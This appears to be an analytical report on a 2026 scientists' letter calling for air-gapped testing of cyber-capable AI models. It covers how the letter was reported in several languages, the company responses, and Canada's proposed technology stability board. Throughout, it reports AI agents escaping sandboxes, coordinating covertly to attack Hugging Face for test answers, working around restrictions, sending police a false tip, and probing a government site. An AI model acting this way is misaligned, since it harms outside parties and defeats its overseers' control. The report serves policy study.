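The letter also competed with related news for attention. On the day it came out, Anthropic warned that small AI models might soon copy themselves across connected devices, according to a headline in The News International. BetaKit links to a report of that warning as evidence that the threat persists. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), the Axios cybersecurity newsletter of the same day, led with the search for ways to control AI agents beyond traditional sandboxes. The newsletter tied the story to an essay by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wanted systems with limits that people can test.

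General news searches found no report on the letter by the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse, the BBC, the *Guardian* or the *New York Times*, and no newspaper editorial about it. The closest to an editorial judgement is Futurism's subheading, "A breath of reasonable air." Lack of interest in the subject probably does not explain the BBC's absence, since the BBC covered the earlier break-ins in an article that BetaKit links to.

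These gaps are weaker evidence than the articles found. Searches can miss broadcasts, print pages and paywalled articles, and a large outlet may have run an agency report that no search engine indexed, so the articles found are only a sample of the coverage. They also understate the letter's reach outside English. For example, the Spanish agency EFE distributed its own report, *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026), which CNN Chile published.

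## How the story changed in other languages

Outlets in at least nine other languages covered the letter. Most of their headlines were about an international body to supervise AI. The few about cutting models off from the internet changed the scientists' demand more, because they applied a measure meant for cyber-capable models to AI in general.

News searches covered only Greek, Turkish, Ukrainian and Russian. Articles in French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and German turned up in other ways, and there are probably more. Nobody searched in Polish, Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, so finding no articles in those languages doesn't mean that none exist.

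### Where the articles came from

Reuters' report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, added two views that are not in the letter: that voluntary commitments are not enough and that advanced models need independent oversight. An article that repeats either view probably derives from Reuters' report, even if it does not name the agency.

The Turkish news site Habertürk based *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı* (2026) on the Reuters report, crediting the article to "Habertürk / Reuters" and starting the summary with "according to Reuters". Sputnik Türkiye's *Bilim insanlarından yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) names no agency, but one of its subheadings is the Reuters line about voluntary commitments. Sputnik Türkiye, which belongs to the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, posted the article at 2:07 p.m. Turkish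 time, about an hour after the letter came out.

The first sentence of Τσαϊλάρη's (2026) article for HuffPost Greece, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, closely translates the Reuters opening, and the site's AI-generated summary above it includes both of Reuters' additions. An article on ВолиньPost, a regional site in western Ukraine, also includes both. ВолиньPost credits the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda* and links to Mezha, the paper's technology site, so the story had probably passed through at least two other newsrooms.

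Three outlets used the letter itself. The Spanish agency EFE quotes it at length, and CNN Chile published that report under EFE's name. *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, cites the letter as its source and translates all three recommendations. Its second sentence matches the Greek article's opening so closely that the writer must have seen the Reuters report too. ИноСМИ (InoSMI), which translates foreign media into Russian and belongs to the same state group as Sputnik, published a translation of the letter with its list of signatories as *ИИ выходит из-под контроля* (2026).

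The other five articles come from technology and advice sites. *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (Antonelli, 2026) appeared on the Brazilian site Olhar Digital, and *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (Amprazis, 2026) on the Greek site Techmaniacs. Both summaries mention independent evaluation or oversight, which suggests that Reuters was again the source. *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) comes from Tamindir, a Turkish software site, and *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques* from Developpez.com, a French site for programmers.

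Вильтовский wrote *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»* for the Russian advice site Лайфхакер (Lifehacker). He wrongly reports that the scientists want models isolated until someone has proved them safe. The dpa-AFX report and Landymore's article contain the same mistake, so he probably relied on one of them or on a text derived from them.

The table lists the demands in the order they appear in each article's headline, summary and opening paragraphs. A dash means the article opens without naming a source.

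| Language | Article | Date in October | Source named | Headline in English | Demands, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Sputnik Türkiye | 13 | – | Scientists' call on AI: set up an international oversight mechanism | Body, registry, isolation |
| Turkish | Habertürk | 14 | Reuters | Scientists call for international oversight of AI | Body, registry |
| Turkish | Tamindir | 14 | – | Warning from AI's pioneers: 400 scientists want international oversight | Body |
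| Greek | Τσαϊλάρη, HuffPost Greece | 13 | – | AI: 400 scientists in the field seek a supervisory body to control AI | Body, registry, isolation |
| Greek | Amprazis, Techmaniacs | 14 | – | Alarm from 400 top scientists: they seek an international "brake" and checks on powerful AI | "Brake", isolation, body, registry |
| Ukrainian | ВолиньPost | 15 | *Ukrainska Pravda* | "Godfathers of AI" and 406 scientists call for AI's immediate disconnection from the internet | Isolation, body, registry |
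| Russian | ИноСМИ | 14 | The letter | AI is getting out of control: scientists worldwide are seriously alarmed | Isolation |
| Russian | Вильтовский, Лайфхакер | Probably 15 | – | "Godfathers of AI" and 400 scientists demand locking powerful neural networks in "sandboxes" | Isolation, body, registry |
| French | *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques* | Undated | – | Two "godfathers of AI" and over 400 scientists demand models' immediate disconnection and an international governance body | Isolation, body |
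| Portuguese | Antonelli, Olhar Digital | 13 | – | Scientists ask for a global body to police advanced AI systems | Body, isolation |
| Spanish | EFE, on CNN Chile | Undated | EFE | More than 410 scientists from some thirty countries demand an international body to supervise AI | Body, registry, isolation |
| Italian | Punto Informatico | 14 | The letter | Over 400 scientists ask for supervision of AI | Body, registry, isolation |

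The German-language report by the Austrian agency APA, on News.at, had a broader headline than most of these, calling for stricter regulation of AI models without mentioning a body or disconnection.

The number of signatories in an article roughly shows how old its information is. ВолиньPost reported 406 on 15 October, but ИноСМИ and Punto Informatico had already reported 415 the day before, so the Ukrainian site was working from an older text. EFE gave "more than 410" in its headline and 420 in its first sentence, probably because someone updated the article but not the headline.

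### Oversight or disconnection

Articles based on the Reuters report tend to lead with the oversight body, as Reuters did. Habertürk, Sputnik Türkiye, HuffPost Greece and Olhar Digital all followed that order. The clearest exception is ВолиньPost, which includes both Reuters additions but starts with isolation, which Reuters put third. Mezha probably made the change, since the web address of its article already refers to a call to isolate AI models from the internet.

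Only some of the technology sites lead with disconnection. Developpez.com does, while Olhar Digital, Tamindir and Punto Informatico lead with the body, and Techmaniacs leads with a "brake" that is neither. Лайфхакер's headline puts isolation first, but Вильтовский's text below it opens with the body and the registry.

The word "godfathers" is a better predictor of a headline about disconnection. All three headlines that put isolation first use it for Hinton and Bengio, and none of the other nine does. In English, Landymore's headline also had both "godfathers" and disconnection, while the Reuters headline on bdnews24 had neither. An exception is dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, which mentions disconnection but doesn't use the word "godfathers".

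The French, Russian and Ukrainian writers may all have drawn on Landymore's article, directly or through others. The Ukrainian and Russian articles appeared after his, which is consistent with this, but the French one is undated. Editors who wanted a dramatic headline may also have independently chosen the most famous signatories and the most drastic demand. Three headlines are too few to decide between these explanations.

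### From cyber-capable models to AI in general

None of the twelve headlines limits the demand to cyber-capable models. The omission matters less when a headline says that scientists want AI supervised, which is vague but close to a familiar policy proposal. It matters more when a headline says that they want AI disconnected from the internet. That would shut down every online chatbot, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the scientists had lost their sense of proportion.

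Only ВолиньPost has a headline about "artificial intelligence" in general. Its text specifies "powerful" models but doesn't mention that the letter is about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The French headline refers to "the models" without specifying which ones. Вильтовский writes "powerful neural networks" in his headline and "autonomous models" in his text. Neither term is a good substitute, because a model can be powerful or autonomous without being very good at hacking.

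His headline also has the scientists demanding sandboxes, which the companies already had. OpenAI's models were in one when they started trying to reach Hugging Face, and he explains in the article that the letter followed repeated escapes from sandboxes. The signatories wanted stronger containment than a sandbox.

Most of the articles that lead with the body include the missing limit further down. Habertürk and Punto Informatico give it in the summary under the headline, and Τσαϊλάρη gives it in her first sentence. EFE doesn't mention it until the seventh paragraph, after referring to "some" AI systems.

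The Greek summary by Amprazis, which the site says an editor checked, changes the demand in another way. It says the experts want to impose an international "brake" on the uncontrolled development of powerful AI. The letter does not ask anyone to slow development. That idea is closer to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company staff. The Greek article's first paragraph is much more accurate and describes an oversight body, stricter safety measures and a record of serious incidents.

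### Small changes with large effects

Reuters reported that the proposed body would oversee containment standards and incident reporting, but in many of the translated headlines it would oversee AI itself. Τσαϊλάρη has both versions, with a body for "the control of AI" in the headline and one for containment standards in the first sentence. EFE made the same change independently of Reuters. It reported that the body would supervise how AI systems work, although the letter's proposal was only for it to standardise best practices and record failures.

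The Brazilian headline makes the body sound even stronger. The verb *fiscalizar* means to check that people are obeying rules, as a tax inspector does, but the letter gives the body no inspectors. Olhar Digital's short description for search engines can even be read as a call for the body to isolate the models, a job the letter gives to developers and testers.

Sputnik Türkiye's article describes a weaker barrier than an air gap. It says the researchers asked for systems "physically or logically" isolated from outside networks. Logical isolation usually means that software rules block traffic between machines that remain connected, so a software filter could meet the request. The article then defines air-gapping as cutting a system's *direct* connection to outside networks. OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection in July, only an intermediary server, and the models got out anyway.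 A Turkish reader could therefore think the scientists were asking for roughly the kind of barrier that had just failed.

Punto Informatico's Italian translation of the recommendations is the most careful version in the table, apart from one error. It keeps both the word "default" and the limit to an initial phase, which most newspapers dropped. But it translates the promise that incident reports will "eventually" become public with *eventualmente*, which means "possibly" or "if need be" in Italian, so publication becomes optional rather than delayed. EFE correctly uses *posteriormente*, "afterwards", and Sputnik Türkiye also says the records will become public later.

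EFE's report has a more serious omission. The signatories give two explanations for the break-ins, unpredictable models and careless security, but the agency reports only the second. It says the scientists consider the incidents "irresponsible" negligence that better sandboxes could have prevented. It also says they want more research on AI safety, but not that they want research into making models behave more predictably. The Russian translation by ИноСМИ keeps both explanations, so its text is much calmer than its headline about AI getting out of control.

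### Local additions

Editors added little about their own countries. Punto Informatico counts 12 Italians among the signatories. EFE mentions several scientists at Spanish universities and research centres without naming them. The list on ИноСМИ includes two, Juan Caballero and Ignacio Cascudo of the IMDEA Software Institute. EFE also names Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher whom Reuters and The Canadian Press do not mention.

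Only the Italian article adds anything substantial about domestic rules. It reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had "recently" described the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as covering the whole development cycle of models. The word "recently" shows that she was not replying to the letter, and the article links to a Reuters report of 9 October. It adds that in late August the European Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies for details of their safety and security measures. The Reuters report on the letter did not mention that a regulator with power over these companies was already questioning them.

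Вильтовский's article contrasts the views of several company heads, including Mark Zuckerberg, and because of Russian law it has a footnote stating that Meta's activities are banned in Russia. The line under the headline warns that AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. That prediction comes from the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon, whom the article names further down, and it is not in the letter.

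ВолиньPost adds nothing about Ukraine. It has a long paragraph on the White House accord and ends with news that AI companies are drawing up plans for a large-scale disaster. Its main photograph shows Hinton and Bengio with Yann LeCun, under a headline about what the "godfathers" want. The article doesn't mention until near the end that LeCun did not sign.

EFE, Punto Informatico, ВолиньPost and Лайфхакер published their stories without interviewing a signatory or a local expert, even though Punto Informatico had counted 12 Italian signatories. None of the four reported a minister's reaction to the letter.

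## Scientists and companies on whether air-gapping is the right remedy

The scientists argue for air gaps on the grounds that AI models have already broken out of badly secured test environments, that worse incidents will follow unless developers change how they work, and that isolation is the kind of containment people can rely on now. Reuters' report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, added a further argument, that voluntary promises by industry are not enough. The letter's demand for compulsory reporting implies something close to this.

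Almost nobody wrote a reply to the letter. Most of the objections come from interviews and essays published between July and early October, so they address the same incidents and some of the same remedies but not the letter's wording.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun called the break-ins "totally preventable" twelve days before the letter came out, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He told her that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In his view, the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

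Вильтовский wrote that LeCun refused to sign the letter. Reuters reported only that he did not sign, and it is unclear whether the organisers asked him. Reuters also calls him "Meta's Yann LeCun", but he no longer works there, so his view should not count as Meta's. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, mentions LeCun's own Paris company, AMI Labs, which is building "world models" for industry.

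LeCun's diagnosis supports containment standards more than it undermines them. If bad sandboxes caused the break-ins, the remedy is good sandboxes, and companies that don't understand security are unlikely to build those unless they're told what a good one looks like. The signatories also blame carelessness, but LeCun rejects their second explanation, that the models behaved unpredictably, and doesn't share the fear of much worse to come. His view does weaken the case for a full air gap, because if competent engineers could have built a secure sandbox, there is less reason to remove the connection altogether.

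Other commentators had reached a similar diagnosis. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argued in July that the systems entered for ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, are designed to get around network restrictions and hack servers. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, also saw flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. But people who agree on the cause can still want outside intervention. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* called for tighter oversight without panic. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told The National (2026) that if a chemical ate through its container and spilt into the surrounding community, people would demand accountability from the company rather than marvel at the chemical.

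LeCun is less convincing when he says that the agents did "exactly" what people had asked. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking exercises, not to organise among themselves or steal the answers from another company.

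In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the security researcher Justin Cappos argues that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers explicitly train them not to. If he is correct, LeCun is right that the agents had no goal of their own, and the signatories are right that developers cannot foresee the means agents will use. In November 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier drew the opposite lesson to LeCun. He suggested in *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* that the greatest danger may come from machines that do exactly what people ask.

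Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is closer to LeCun. Вильтовский describes him as firmly opposed to strict limits on AI development, unlike Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who favour slowing down. Zuckerberg thinks companies can build AI responsibly within ordinary constraints, and he rejects the idea of an AI that does whatever it wants. Вильтовский gives no date or occasion for these remarks, so they cannot count as a reply to the letter, and they are not really about air gaps. A test network without an outside connection is an ordinary engineering constraint, and it would have kept Meta's own model from reaching the outside company it hacked.

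### Whether worse incidents will follow

A day later, Demis Hassabis gave some support to the signatories' prediction of more damaging incidents. Hassabis is co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, which had its own break-in to explain. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026), he called the hacks "early warning shots". He said they had done little damage because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", but that this could change within the next year or two if companies and governments did not do more to secure them.

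In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same lack of damage. They have long argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They think it helps that the public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, because companies then have time to react. The signatories' warning was also conditional, so the two groups differ mainly in how much they trust companies to use that time.

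Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. The figure counts odd behaviour rather than break-ins, and most of the episodes may be trivial, but it makes it hard to treat the summer's cases as a handful of isolated accidents.

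The scientists singled out critical infrastructure, but the evidence about it concerns a different attacker, a person who chooses the target. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on US water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in June the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that new models were transforming both attack and defence within "months". Such attacks show that water and power systems are exposed, but an air gap around a developer's test machines would not stop a criminal who uses a model that is already on sale.

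### How much safety an air gap adds

OpenAI's breach is the best evidence for isolation over filtering. Axios reported in July that the models escaped their sandbox through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The flaw was in third-party software that OpenAI ran on its own network.

A hacking test is meant to measure how well a model finds flaws in code. Because a filter is also code, it offers less protection as the model gets better. An air gap doesn't rely on that software, which is a good reason to call it "high-assurance".

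An air gap also lets testers rely less on guessing what a model will do. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois criticised OpenAI for judging the models' intent only once, at the start of the test. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, he argues that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and that staff should reconsider whether to continue with every new capability or tool. This is sensible advice, but staff have to follow it every time, in every run. With an air gap, a missed reassessment matters less because the model still has no route out.

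Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, asked in The Stack why OpenAI's agents had access to a caching proxy, the intermediary server from which they fetched software. He called that access "entirely unnecessary". If he is right, OpenAI could have isolated the agents and still learned what it wanted to know about the models.

Other tests would lose more from an air gap. An article on the French programmers' site Developpez.com, *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet?* ("Why can't we simply stop malicious AIs from accessing the internet?"), was online before the letter. It quotes researchers who say that a strict air gap reduces realism, and its headline describes isolated tests as safer but less useful. Less realism can also affect safety, because a developer may underestimate a model that does worse in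 an artificial network than it would on the real internet, and release it with weak safeguards. The air gap would then have prevented an accident during the test but made one after release more likely. How serious this problem is depends on how well testers can imitate the internet, which the letter does not discuss.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a broader remedy they call AI control, meaning security measures that keep agents within bounds whatever the agents are trying to do. They agree with LeCun that OpenAI neglected its protections and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Unlike him, they do not think old security practices are enough, because agents keep getting more capable. They want funding to research control, turn existing techniques into usable tools, and change companies so that staff use them. They think an extra dollar would do more good there than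 in alignment research, whereas the signatories asked for work on both.

In this programme, an air gap is a stopgap. Its great short-term advantage is that it needs no new research, but a company learns nothing from it about supervising a model with a network connection.

### Agents, online services and downloadable models

Air-gapping becomes less practical as a model moves from testing into use. A developer can run a test offline, but many companies sell models as agents that read websites, send messages or work on a customer's servers, and these agents can't do their jobs without a connection. For these products, the useful part of the letter is its proposal to tie a model's permissions to how well people can predict its behaviour.

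A model sold as an online service is technically easier to isolate, since its developer could withdraw it in an afternoon. The commercial problem is larger, because every customer would lose access, including those who use the model to repair their own software. Searches turned up no published estimate of what default isolation would cost developers or their customers.

Models with published weights, the numerical values that anyone can download to run a model, are the hardest case. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio himself warned in April that users can strip out the safeguards a company builds into such a model, and that releasing models with strong hacking skills this way could give those skills to bad actors. An air gap during training and testing would also give no protection after publication. The letter could have addressed this by asking developers to delay or withhold publication,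 but it does not.

Downloadable models also have defensive uses. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the traces of the July attack with leading commercial models, the models refused to process the material, so the team ran a downloadable model on its own machines. This account comes from a blog post by MindStudio, which sells AI products, so it deserves some caution. If the account is accurate, it complicates the argument on both sides. A defender can use a capable model without an internet connection, but only if the developer makes the weights available to download. The commercial models were online but didn't help, because their filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker.

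### The companies' August letter

The call conflicts most sharply with the companies' own letter on cyber defence, published on 27 August, the day after OpenAI's full report on the breach. TechInformed later counted more than 150 organisations behind the letter, including Hugging Face itself. The companies wanted to get cyber-capable models to hospitals, water utilities and local governments as fast as possible, while the scientists wanted to keep those models isolated.

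The text on OpenAI's site lists tasks for four groups. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies should help operators of critical infrastructure use AI for defence. Governments should pay for this and speed up "trusted access" programmes, which open advanced models to approved users. Developers of the most advanced models should provide access, money and training. OpenAI had made the underlying argument in July, immediately after admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach, when it said such models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed.

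The two groups of signatories worried about different attackers. The companies were concerned about other people using AI. Several of them had just disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems, yet their letter contains nothing about sandboxes or internet access during tests. Its closest request is that developers make agents traceable and share good practice in monitoring them. The scientists wrote nothing about how defenders would get the models they need.

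One possible compromise is for developers to isolate models while training and testing them, then release them to vetted defenders. This would satisfy much of both letters, but not the companies' recommendation of "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage". That means ordinary products used by a great many people, and no vetting programme could cover every organisation like a small town's water utility within months. If the companies are right that defenders have only a short time, a long isolation would leave defenders waiting while attackers used whatever was already available.

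Axios and TechInformed point out that the August letter contains no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money. Some signatories sell what it recommends. 1Password, which makes a password manager, used the letter to draw attention to its own connections with AI agents.

### What companies did about internet access

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations before the scientists called for air-gapping. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a model sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact minimal.

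The suspension is close to the default that the letter proposed four days later, at least for testing. It does not cover the products Anthropic sells, and it is unclear whether "internal" includes tests in an environment supplied by an outside firm such as Irregular, where Anthropic's three summer incidents took place. Turning off live access also does not necessarily create an air gap, since a machine may still be linked to other parts of the company's network, as OpenAI's was.

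OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and late September, according to Parekh. On 23 October, ten days after the letter, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) added that the models would work in a closed environment with stored copies of web content. A model can learn to search and read using these copies without accessing live websites.

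OpenAI has closed off its models' internet access at the stage where they first got online without permission, in May. But according to ynet, the company conceded that it could not yet disconnect its infrastructure from the internet completely. That admission is the most concrete evidence in the debate about feasibility, because a leading developer with strong reason to try, after months of incidents, had not achieved a full air gap. Ynet and a second outlet present the change as a reaction to the incidents, and the timing alone is not evidence that the letter influenced it.

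Both sides of the argument about voluntary promises can cite these decisions. No law or international body forced Anthropic or OpenAI to act, so companies evidently can restrict themselves. But both waited until their models had interfered with outsiders, and both can reverse the decision at any time. OpenAI may have had earlier notice. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Cappos sees competition as the underlying problem, since it gives a company little reason to accept controls that its rivals do without.

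Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Unlike the letter's proposals, liability would let a company choose its own form of containment, with or without an air gap, and make it pay if that containment failed. Lawmakers would not have to define "cyber-capable", but liability helps a victim only after the damage, and only if the victim can find out whose model caused it. A registry of incidents would make this easier to find out.

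Searches found no statement by an AI company that names the letter or answers a question about it, but the heads of some companies supported parts of it in other settings. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for AI safety legislation on 14 October at the same conference where Hassabis spoke, and Amodei published proposals for such legislation in November. According to The News International, Hassabis treated the need for an international body as self-evident. He wanted it to run a certification process that was proportionate to the risks and could change quickly with the technology. Such a body could refuse to certify models, which would give it more power than the scientists had asked for.

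## Canada and its proposal for a technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea of an international body for AI safety in mid-September, about four weeks before the letter appeared. His artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, soon called it a "technology stability board". Incident reporting is the one clear function it shares with the body the scientists wanted. Searches found no reply to the letter from either man, and in early December Solomon was still arguing that countries needed to set up the board.

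### Solomon's statements in September

Solomon began September without a proposal. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon was in Edmonton the next day to launch an AI literacy programme, and reporters asked him about Coxon. According to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026), he acknowledged "real concerns" but said such warnings weren't new. He thought the dangers had regulatory and technical solutions, and pointed to measures in the government's privacy legislation. He said Canada was working with other countries on ways to protect citizens, but did not mention a new organisation.

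Carney did so about a week later. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), he favoured a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20, a group of large economies, founded that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It has no legal power over banks or countries. Its members agree on recommendations, which each then carries out at home.

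Solomon took the idea to other governments. The Canadian Press reported talks with other G20 countries on 18 September. The government later described a meeting on that date as one of "like-minded ministers", which suggests a smaller group than the full G20, since the G20 includes China and Russia. On 22 September Solomon spoke with his counterparts in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release.

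On the same day, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. The statement, which Carney signed, asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes its reference to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", so these governments had the summer's break-ins in mind three weeks before the scientists wrote about them.

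President Trump told the General Assembly that day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. This was a serious problem for Canada's plan because the United States belongs to the G7 and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the four companies whose models had broken into outside systems.

Solomon sounded more cautious on 23 September. "We are absolutely advocating alongside our partners," he told reporters in Ottawa. When they asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he turned to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He did claim a "very leading" role for Canada through its $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The agency concluded that the government was not taking a leading role internationally.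 That is a fair reading, but a minister hoping to win over Washington also had a reason not to present the board as a Canadian project the day after Trump's speech.

The fullest description of the board from September appeared on the 30th in The Hub, a Canadian news and opinion site. According to a summary of it in BetaKit's article on the letter, the board would regulate testing, model evaluation and model release, and would include mechanisms for reporting incidents. Reports of Solomon's G7 talks had not mentioned incident reporting, the function that most resembles the scientists' proposal. He had therefore added it, or at least made it public, two weeks before their letter came out.

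### The board and the scientists' body compared

Solomon described the board again at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November. He called it an "international cooperative mechanism" that would let countries "get together on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting, and model release" (Jäger 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

The four functions are the same as in September, but "get together on" is much weaker than "regulate". "Regulate" was the journalist's word, so Solomon may have meant a forum for cooperation all along. If so, "regulator" describes the Canadian board less accurately than the September reports suggest.

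| Function | Technology stability board, as Solomon described it | Body the letter asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Countries cooperate on both, and the board evaluates models before release | Does not test models |
| Model release | Countries cooperate, with no stated power to block a release | No role |
| Incident reporting | Included, with no stated duty to report and no promise to publish | Compulsory for containment failures, with eventual publication |
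| Standards for containment and alignment | Not among the four functions | Main task |
| Members | Governments | Not specified |

The two plans differ most on testing. Solomon wants governments to know what a model can do before the public gets it. The scientists are worried about what a model may do to outsiders while it is being tested. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and one of them was an unreleased research model. An evaluation shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

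More evaluation could add to the danger, because government evaluators can also have containment failures, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in July. Solomon has not said whether the board would run tests itself or rely on national institutes, or how anyone would contain the models. The letter's standards would fill that gap, and the two bodies could work well together, one deciding how to test safely and the other organising the tests.

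The board could act on model release, which the scientists' body could not. The last chance to intervene with a downloadable model is just before publication, when Solomon wants governments to evaluate models. But countries could "get together" on release merely by sharing their findings. Only an agreed power to delay publication would keep a dangerous downloadable model out of circulation.

Both plans include incident reporting, but Solomon has not said whether companies would have to report, whether victims could, or who would read the reports. A confidential exchange between governments would help officials learn from accidents, but it would do little for accountability, the scientists' other aim, because neither the public nor other companies would find out what had gone wrong.

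Solomon's list does not include standards, but the Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of standard-setting bodies, so a board modelled on it might do the same. Canada also supports international standards in principle, since Carney signed the UN statement. It is unclear whether the technology stability board is meant to be the institution in that statement.

A technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could agree on sensible limits that most of its members would have no legal means of imposing. The Financial Stability Board's recommendations are influential because its members include regulators that can give orders to banks. Few countries have a regulator with similar power over AI developers. In November, Canada was still setting up a digital regulator, which Solomon promised would "have teeth to hold big tech accountable".

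BetaKit reported on 13 October that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works" in the form of the Canadian board. The Canadian proposal overlaps with the letter on incident reporting, at least in outline, but not on containment, the letter's main subject. BetaKit, not Solomon, linked the two proposals.

### The attempted intrusion at Library and Archives Canada

On 30 September, Transluce, a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity, reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, the Canadian government's national library and archive.

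The attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June. According to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), they involved 899 search queries into divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the queries carried "attack payloads", pieces of text or code meant to exploit a weakness in the site. Since the other 886 did not, the agent may have been looking for historical records and tried to break in when ordinary searches didn't find them. OpenAI's models had likewise broken into Hugging Face only to get the answers to a test.

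The government's response was brief. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that Canada saw no indications that anyone had compromised its systems. BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) attributes the same assessment to a Canadian security agency and calls the attempts "OpenAI-style", which describes a resemblance but does not identify who was responsible. The first attempt came two days after the date OpenAI gives for its models' first unauthorised internet access, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

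Canadians learned about the attempts nearly four months after the second one, from a private lab in another country. They might not have learned any sooner from the registry the scientists want. It would record containment failures, and an agent whose operator had deliberately given it internet access could attack a website without escaping from anything. Solomon's term "incident reporting" is broader and could cover such a case, if he means it to.

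The Canadian Press mentions the attempted hack in the archives case near the end of its report on the letter, then turns in the next sentence to Solomon and the technology stability board. That sentence refers to his September talks with the G7, which took place eight days before Transluce published its findings and three weeks before the scientists published theirs. The agency added his earlier position as background, but a reader could easily mistake it for a reaction to the hack or the letter.

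### The day of the letter

Solomon was in London on 13 October, where Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. The joint announcement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), mentions neither the letter nor the technology stability board. Officials must have negotiated it earlier, so the shared date is probably a coincidence. The announcement does mention that Carney signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched at the UN on 21 September. This is probably the 20-country statement, which the press dated a day later.

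Parts of the partnership are closer to the letter's proposals than the board is. The two governments promised to work on compatible AI security standards, so that one country can recognise practices developed in the other, and to identify where common international standards should come next. They also plan regular exchanges on the risks of the most advanced models and on good practice in evaluating them. The announcement does not mention sandboxes or air gaps, but standards for secure testing would fit within this work.

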